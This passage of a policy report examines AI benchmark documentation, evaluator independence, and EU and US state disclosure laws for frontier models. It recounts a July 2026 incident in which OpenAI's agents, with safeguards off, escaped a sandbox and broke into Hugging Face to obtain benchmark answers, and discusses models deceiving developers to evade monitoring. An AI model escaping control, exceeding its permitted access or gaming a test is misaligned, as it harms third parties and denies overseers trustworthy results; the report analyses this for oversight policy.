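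The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether an outsider can run the test. The makers of 14 benchmarks had neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy script for reproducing the original results, and four more had a script that reproduced only some of them. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had the lowest score at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Anthropic reported results on both when it introduced Claude 3, without mentioning the difference in quality.

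The grades weight all criteria equally, so comments in the code count as much as a measure of uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues admit that a benchmark's makers could raise their grade by meeting the easy criteria first. The grades also don't show whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim, which only a specialist in the subject could judge.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes documenting benchmarks on a standard form rather than grading them. The form covers a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring, risks, legal status and limitations, as well as uses it doesn't support. It has no entry for who paid for the benchmark or who has seen the answers. To test it, the researchers had a language model draft 100 completed forms from published papers and asked the papers' authors to check them. Of the 25 authors who replied, 10 found everything correct or asked for only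 minor changes.

Ten people who use benchmarks also reviewed a sample card. Most thought cards like it would help them choose and understand a benchmark, and nearly all wanted the card to include a sample question and answer. But eight of the ten were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, so their approval is weak evidence that a company choosing a model would read such a card, let alone pay more because of it.

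EvalCards describe a model instead of a benchmark. Each card lists the model's scores, the metric and prompting method for each score, and any risk assessments by outsiders. Dhar and colleagues say that researchers still need to test how useful the cards are and how much work they take.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects existing records of benchmarks, test runs and models and flags what is missing, without asking anyone to fill in a form. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, which makes it the broadest survey of how developers and others report scores.

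The records for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 93.9%. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' records contained none.

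For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

The survey also found that the median benchmark had three of the 28 documentation fields it should have, or 10.7%. This figure probably understates how well benchmark makers document their work. The software matched only 211 of the 635 benchmarks with a detailed card, so the median benchmark had no card, even if its makers had published a good paper. Similarly, some settings that developers stated in technical reports may never have reached the database. Reuel and colleagues maintain that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same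 sources. They are probably right about most of the missing settings, but the exact percentages depend on what their software could collect.

| Proposal | What it documents | Who does the work | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterBench | Quality of a benchmark | Two reviewers | 92 judgments, or about 8 hours at five minutes each |
| BenchmarkCards | Contents of a benchmark | A language model, then the benchmark's authors | Perhaps an hour of checking |
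| EvalCards | A model's scores | The developer | Under an hour if it kept its settings |
| Evaluation Cards | Scores across many models | Software | Very little per score once the system exists |

The times are estimates and don't come from the papers. The one-hour estimate for a BenchmarkCard is based on the 40 minutes a model card took in Liang and colleagues' Hugging Face experiment.

Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) consider handwritten cards too laborious for wide use, so *Auto-BenchmarkCard* automates most of the work. A language model writes the card, and other software splits it into single statements and scores each one from 0 (the sources contradict it) to 1 (they support it). People or another model then correct the doubtful statements. This saves time, but software can't collect information that nobody published. The check can also miss a misleading card. For example,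 a card that lists only Portuguese would pass even if the benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions on Portuguese.

A developer could supply much of the missing information at almost no cost. For example, it has to choose a limit on output length before running the test, and could publish that number in seconds. Cost therefore can't explain why such settings are missing. A likelier reason is that few readers look for them, so a developer loses no customers by leaving them out.

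Reporting uncertainty costs more because the developer has to repeat the test. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, so five runs at that price would cost about $94,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but a university group often can't.

### Who pays for a good benchmark

Anyone can use a public benchmark, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose one costs $1 million a year to build, check and update, and is worth $300,000 a year to each of ten developers. Together they gain $3 million, but none of them would pay $1 million alone. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay $100,000 and come out $200,000 ahead, but each would gain more if the other nine paid the whole cost.

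A single developer will fund the whole benchmark if it gets an extra benefit worth more than $700,000. For example, it might choose a subject that suits its models or see the test problems before its competitors do. Everyone else then has a reason to distrust the benchmark, because the developer funded it to get that advantage.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished math problems that the research organization Epoch AI created with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of that announcement. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep it secret until then.

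Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems to FrontierMath still didn't know that OpenAI had funded it. They had agreed to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. An Epoch contractor complained about this online, and the funding became widely known through the discussion in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing either the funding or OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

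OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said Epoch could verify results independently using a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. But *bruce's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this set didn't exist yet, citing a statement by Epoch's Elliot Glazer. So when the score was announced, nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed it on problems that were new to the company.

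There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Besiroglu said the company had verbally agreed not to. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power to get its own higher score. The set of problems had also changed, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but it does show why outsiders wanted a score from someone other than the company that had funded the benchmark and built the model.

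Epoch AI responded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* by promising to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to tell the public as well. It also said that OpenAI had commissioned an even harder set of problems. Disclosure lets readers judge a sponsor's influence, but the sponsor keeps whatever access it has paid for.

The benchmark also needed much more checking than its early scores suggested. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026, describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, or nearly 150 of about 350. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Not every error would have changed a model's score, but developers had advertised results on the uncorrected set for more than a year.

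Keeping the problems secret limits contamination, but it may also have made the errors harder to find, because few mathematicians can read the problems and notice mistakes. Sponsors could instead pay experts to recheck the problems. At four hours each, 350 problems would take 1,400 hours, and the work would produce no impressive new score. Sponsors are therefore likely to prefer paying for new benchmarks over repairing old ones.

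Large customers could encourage better benchmark documentation. BetterBench mentions government contracts, legislation and publication by independent bodies as possible ways to standardize the reporting of scores. If a government accepted only well-documented benchmarks as evidence, every bidder would have a reason to help maintain them.

### When a company pays the people who check it

Outside testers have a conflict of interest if they depend on the company they judge. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal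 limit, although the true figures were typically higher.

For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully than those hired by the other plants, and they passed far fewer plants that should have failed. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

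A tester that depends on a developer for future work can profit from softening a harsh report. Suppose the tester hopes for $1.5 million of future work from the developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of getting that work from 90% to 50%. Softening the report is then worth $600,000 on average. If someone repeats the test, suppose there is a one in five chance of exposing the softened report, which would cost the tester $1.5 million of business elsewhere. That is an average loss of $300,000, so the tester still comes out ahead by softening the report. But if a central body assigns the work regardless of the results, the tester gains nothing from softening the report and still faces the average loss of $300,000 if the test is repeated.

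The experiment can't show which change did the most good, because the researchers made several together. Random assignment without repeat measurements would remove an auditor's reason to please a client but would not catch a lazy auditor. Gujarat's pollution regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. It is uncertain whether plants would have responded the same way to auditors without a regulator's backing.

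Credit ratings are a second case. Until around 1970, investors paid American rating agencies for bond ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, partly because investors could easily copy ratings that someone else had paid for. In a 2012 study, John Jiang and colleagues compared ratings from the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged issuers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's also started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

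Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, but the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Issuers paid for the ratings, but that doesn't explain all of the downgrades, because poor models and the collapse in house prices also contributed. Still, an agency that applied stricter standards could expect to lose business to a competitor. AI developers could similarly shop for a lenient evaluator if customers accepted a pass from any evaluator.

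Investors originally paid the rating agencies, and anyone who didn't pay had no right to the ratings. An issuer that pays for a rating, by contrast, wants everyone to see it. Similarly, if business customers paid for private tests of AI models, the testers would have a reason to be strict, but the public might never learn the results.

### Who gives evaluators access to frontier models

Third-party evaluators of frontier models often depend on developers more for access than for money. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, has said that developers don't pay it for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. Both need a developer's permission to test a model before release or without its usual safeguards. If they could lose that permission by writing a critical report, they have much the same reason to be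 lenient as an auditor paid by the developer.

Developers may also control what evaluators publish. When METR reported on GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR had received more information than usual for that evaluation, so accepting this condition may have been sensible. But readers can't tell what a report would have said without such a condition, even if the developer asked for no changes.

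An evaluator can avoid this dependence by testing open-weight models or released commercial ones, as Epoch did with o3. But these tests come too late to influence the decision to release the model, and a commercial product's safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, describes further conflicts. Many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that want laws requiring more evaluations, so opponents can easily portray those groups as creating business for their allies. Leicht also thinks evaluators have an incentive to look for dramatic capabilities, which attract media coverage. Developers may welcome such findings too, because a frightening result suggests a powerful product. Tests of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use get less attention, though they may be more informative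 for customers.

He proposes separating those who sell evaluations from those who campaign for them. Government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire for-profit companies to carry out the tests. As in the Gujarat arrangement, the company under examination would no longer choose the examiner. This would work only if the institutes had enough money and developers had to cooperate.

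In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting third-party evaluators who would work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could watch a model during training and read internal records, so they would depend less on what the developer chose to show them. But working alongside the developer's staff every day could make them more reluctant to criticize.

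How independent they are will depend on the detailed terms:

- If the developer selects and pays the evaluators, they face the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat. Developers could pay into a common fund instead, with another body making the assignments.
- If the developer can dismiss them at any time, access is still something they can lose. A fixed term would help.
- If the developer can veto their reports, the public gets only the findings it accepts. It could have a limited right to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, with the report stating how much it removed.

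Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and their staff may have worked for one of the developers or hope to. With only four or five qualified evaluators, a developer would soon be assigned the same ones again. The assigning body would also have to keep evaluators from passing one developer's secrets to another.

### Whether evaluators have clear claims to check

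An auditor in Gujarat could compare a measured emission with a legal limit. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nothing similar exists for the risk of losing control of AI. She values third-party checks but thinks it is too early to talk of auditing and verification. In her view, developers' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that test.

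Cotra argues that developers and outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She sees three main benefits. Developers could learn which safety methods work for their competitors, details that legal and social obstacles make hard to share privately. Scientists outside the companies, who stand to gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

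One reply is that some claims are already clear enough to check. An evaluator can establish whether a developer ran the tests in its safety framework, whether a safeguard was switched on, or whether a training run stopped when the developer said it did. These checks could begin now and would expose a developer that had lied, though they would not show that a model is safe.

Auditing may also lead to clearer claims. From the early 1930s, American law required companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts, but the accounting profession issued its first official standards only in 1939. Auditors had to work with unsettled rules, and their disagreements showed where rules were needed. But the comparison favors Cotra in one respect, because accountants in 1933 could already count cash and debts, while evaluators don't yet have an agreed measure of a model's tendency to resist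 control.

Publishing the evidence also has limits, because some of it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. An embedded evaluator can examine material that no developer would release. Cotra accepts that full transparency is impossible. METR described its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but didn't publish its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader of the report could still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

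Her proposal also needs funding. As with benchmarks, each developer would rather read its rivals' results than pay for its own. A common fund could pay for investigations as well as evaluators, provided that the developers with the most to hide couldn't opt out.

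## What the law requires developers to publish

Developers can choose whether to pay into a common fund or answer a transparency index, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on what developers of the largest models must disclose. The three states require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. The EU collects more detail than the states do, but most of it goes only to officials.

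### The four regimes

The EU's AI Act applies to every general-purpose model (roughly what American researchers call a foundation model) and adds stricter duties for the most powerful ones. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet those duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act.

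The first of the three state laws was California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now shares most of its wording with SB 53. Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois entries below follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as it stood before final passage, so the enacted law may differ in some details.

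| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 2027, framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who is covered | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
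| Public | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and risk report where necessary | Framework; report at release, with summaries of risk tests | As in California, plus a list of registered developers | As in New York, plus an annual audit report |
| Authority only | Technical documentation, full framework and risk report, incident reports | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | As in California | As in California |
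| Permitted redactions | Sensitive commercial information, details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, conflicts with other laws | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
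| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York |

The EU's stricter duties apply to models trained with less computation than the state laws require. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of the states' threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out the definitions that the department must review every year.

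Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have few duties under the state laws. They must publish basic facts such as a model's intended uses, report serious incidents, and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers, so a smaller one could break these rules without risking a fine under those laws.

A developer that redacts something must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, which the skeptical buyer in Milgrom's model needs to know. But the states require only summaries, and a developer can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without redacting anything.

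### One model from training to an incident

Suppose in 2028 a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to sell it in the EU, New York and Illinois. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU threshold. It must also have registered in New York and Illinois. The public can see the company's name on the states' lists and read its safety framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased models and when it uses outside testers. But the company sets its own danger thresholds, and because the law makes it follow its framework, it has a reason to word it vaguely.

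The company's engineers then use the model for four months before release. None of the states treats this as deployment, so the company doesn't yet have to publish anything about the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't see these summaries. Arnold and Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law and AI, 2026) that a duty to report assessments can backfire unless the law also sets a minimum standard for them, because a company that assesses less has less to report.

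By release day, the company must publish a report, usually as part of its system card. The report lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and summarizes the catastrophic-risk tests, their results and any part outsiders played in them. The states don't require the company to report on coding ability, hallucinations or bias. In Europe, the public also gets a summary of the training data, while a company that has signed the code sends a much fuller risk report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

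Three months later, the company discovers that a thief has copied the model's weights. Under the EU code, it should tell the AI Office within five days. The states require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. All three states exempt these reports from public records laws. The public can expect only an annual summary without company names, which California must publish from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

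Illinois also makes the company hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that New York was considering annual audits too, but the version of the RAISE Act that takes effect in January doesn't require them.

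### Whether anyone could repeat a benchmark score

No regime requires developers to publish enough detail for the public to repeat their benchmark tests. The state laws don't mention capability benchmarks. They require summaries of catastrophic-risk test results, and a developer could probably comply by naming the test and stating that the model stayed below the threshold. It doesn't have to publish the prompt, the harness or the number of attempts.

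Illinois also requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help software such as Evaluation Cards collect and compare them, but a machine-readable summary can still omit the settings.

EU law comes closest to requiring developers to publish how they test their models. The AI Act requires the developer of a model in the high-risk tier to document how it evaluated the model, including the criteria and metrics, and under the code of practice, risk tests should be reproducible. Officials can ask for this material, but customers and rival developers have no right to it. The code's reproducibility standard covers only tests of systemic risk, so it wouldn't require a developer to explain a coding score in a launch post.

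### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes. This means that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.
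- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An agent that destroyed $900 million in business records without hurting anyone would fall outside the first three categories. A collapse in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that damages property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

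The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested this definition. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the benchmark answers. Nobody was hurt, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that only the deception category could apply.

They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, because the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every available means, and the facts public in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI hadn't designed this one to provoke an attack on a real company. The requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy, because they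 consider an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage far less serious than the mass harm the law describes. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

A regulator could reasonably disagree, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had just shown they could do both. But a company's lawyers will read an unclear duty in the company's favor, and confidential reports make it hard for outsiders to check their decision.

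Only California's law was in force at the time. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' role on July 21, so California would have required a report by August 5 at the latest. New York's 72-hour rule would have moved that deadline to July 24. Either state would have required little more than the date, the reason the incident qualified and a short description, and OpenAI voluntarily told the public more than that.

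The EU's code fits the event better because it lists cyberattacks among the serious incidents developers should report within five days. But the Act itself defines serious incidents mainly by the harm they cause, and one of the models involved wasn't on the market, so OpenAI could have disputed the duty to report under the code too.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. They would allow more time for reports that aren't urgent. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which might fill some of the gap, but it probably couldn't rewrite a definition in the statute. California's annual review covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

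### Claims that mislead customers

American consumer-protection law covers many claims that the frontier laws don't. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, whatever the company's size or the subject of the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

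Two cases against smaller companies show how this could apply to test scores. In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, when independent testing had found 53% on general text. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI produced a severe hallucination less than once in 100,000 cases. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain what any such figure in its marketing means and how it is calculated. That explanation is more useful to customers than the benchmark documentation any of the three state laws would require.

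A misleading comparison would be harder to challenge than a false number. In OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 table, Astra's 99.9% came from one harness and its rivals' scores came from another. A regulator could argue that the table as a whole is misleading despite its footnote. OpenAI could answer that every number was accurate, that it disclosed the change in settings, and that ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores the same day. The FTC does not seem to have brought a case against a frontier developer over a benchmark score.

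Competitors can also sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. They know the benchmarks well and lose sales when a rival exaggerates, but suing over a rival's selective scores invites scrutiny of their own scores.

Like the securities rules on exaggeration, consumer law penalizes omissions much less readily than specific false claims about safety, such as a statement that outsiders had tested a model when they hadn't. Omissions are usually legal unless they make something else the company said misleading.

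### Proposals and promises

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence imposes no legal duty, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

A developer's promise to have an external audit can acquire some legal force. SB 53 requires a large developer to carry out the audit if it includes the promise in its safety framework. The developer also risks a deception case if it falsely tells customers that an auditor has approved its controls.

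Two California bills from 2025 proposed ways to organize outside checks on AI. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organizations to certify AI models, and an early version offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but they could have looked for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would have required developers to publish their test results.

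### Fines and enforcement so far

The state fines are tiny for the largest developers. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois equals about 24 minutes of revenue. A 3% fine in the EU would be nearly $2 billion.

Suppose that publishing a proper risk report would delay a launch by a week and cost the developer 1% of that week's revenue. For a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, that is $12.5 million. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would be less than the cost of the delay, and a fine is far from certain. The total could be higher if a court counted several violations, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them, so a developer that repeats one false statement in ten documents might face one fine or ten.

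Under consumer law, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could reach $250 million if a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the attorney general to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group was arguing for a stronger federal law, but SB 53's text supports the criticism. The law does protect employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

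There seems to be no public record of a fine under SB 53. The best-known alleged violation involves GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as having "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests hadn't shown this ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could check OpenAI's conduct against the public framework, but OpenAI had written the ambiguous rule itself.

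The FTC may become more active. In September 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, though an investigation doesn't mean any of them broke the law.

### Whether Congress will override the states

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding the state rules. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these actions is a statute. They put pressure on states, but SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

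The main bill in Congress has changed considerably. A bipartisan draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

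After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had published a summary but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte.

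Industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for the frontier laws, which closely resemble one another and spare smaller companies most of the work. On the other side, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association asked Congress on November 22 for a national framework that preserves state authority over consumers, workers and children and leaves national and international risks to the federal government.

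A federal minimum could leave Illinois's audits in place while giving every other state at least some disclosure rules. Someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which is hard when one law requires faster incident reports and another requires more detailed ones. The president could also veto the bill, and the Democrats' roughly 259 House seats are well short of the 290 votes needed to override him if every member votes.

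## How legal duties and market pressure affect each other

A disclosure law can change both what a developer has to publish and how much customers reward it for being open. The reward may grow because customers can compare companies, or shrink because every company publishes the same cautious text. The state laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured either effect. The best evidence comes from restaurants, food makers and surgeons, after governments made information about their quality public.

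### How a law could help or hurt

A common format makes disclosure cheaper and comparison easier. In the earlier example, no developer discloses if proof costs 10 and buyers pay for only a fifth of a model's safety (*s* = 0.2). If a standard test and form cut the cost to 2, the cutoff falls to 20 (2 × 2 / 0.2), and 80% of developers disclose even without a legal duty.

Penalties for false claims can make a developer's claims believable. Suppose a developer could earn $20 million by falsely claiming that outsiders had tested its model, and has a one in ten chance of being caught. Lying is profitable on average unless the penalty is more than $200 million. A $1 million state fine is far too small to deter it, though damages from an investor lawsuit might be large enough.

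A legal minimum can also protect careful companies from rivals that spend less on safety. Suppose a careful developer spends $50 million on safety and customers pay it $20 million more as a result. It ends up $30 million behind a rival that spends nothing. If a law makes the rival spend $40 million, the careful developer spends only $10 million more. Customers might pay $4 million extra for that smaller difference, which would leave the careful developer $6 million behind.

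Companies may treat the legal minimum as a target, as the developer does in Laufer and colleagues' model when it leaves the safety work to the specialist. Lawyers may replace figures with general warnings, and anything a company admits may help someone sue it.

| Possible effect of a law | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| A common format helps comparison | Customers respond to differences they used to ignore |
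| Penalties make claims credible | False claims become rarer and customers give the rest more weight |
| A minimum protects careful companies | The worst companies improve and the careful ones lose less business to them |
| Companies stop at the minimum | Results bunch just above the threshold and the best companies cut back |
| Lawyers make reports vaguer | Reports contain fewer figures and more general warnings |
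| Candor supplies evidence for lawsuits | Open companies face more suits and inquiries than silent ones with similar incidents |

An AI disclosure law can have several of these effects at once. If the worst company's safety score rises from 10 to 40 and the best company's falls from 80 to 60, their average rises from 45 to 50 even though the best company's products have become less safe. Researchers studying such a law would therefore need results for each company.

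Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that hadn't. But signing is voluntary, so companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. To tell whether signing made a difference, researchers would need to know how open the companies were beforehand.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

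Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded with a new rule within a month. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a grade: A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89, and C for 70 to 79. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card with their score.

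*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores and sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants before and after the change. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times. Before a city adopted it, restaurants there received the same card but could choose whether to display it, so the study could compare compulsory with voluntary disclosure.

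Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to display their grade cards, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. They rose by 3.25 points where display was voluntary. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by about 1% for those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so moving from a B to an A was worth roughly $13,000 in sales.

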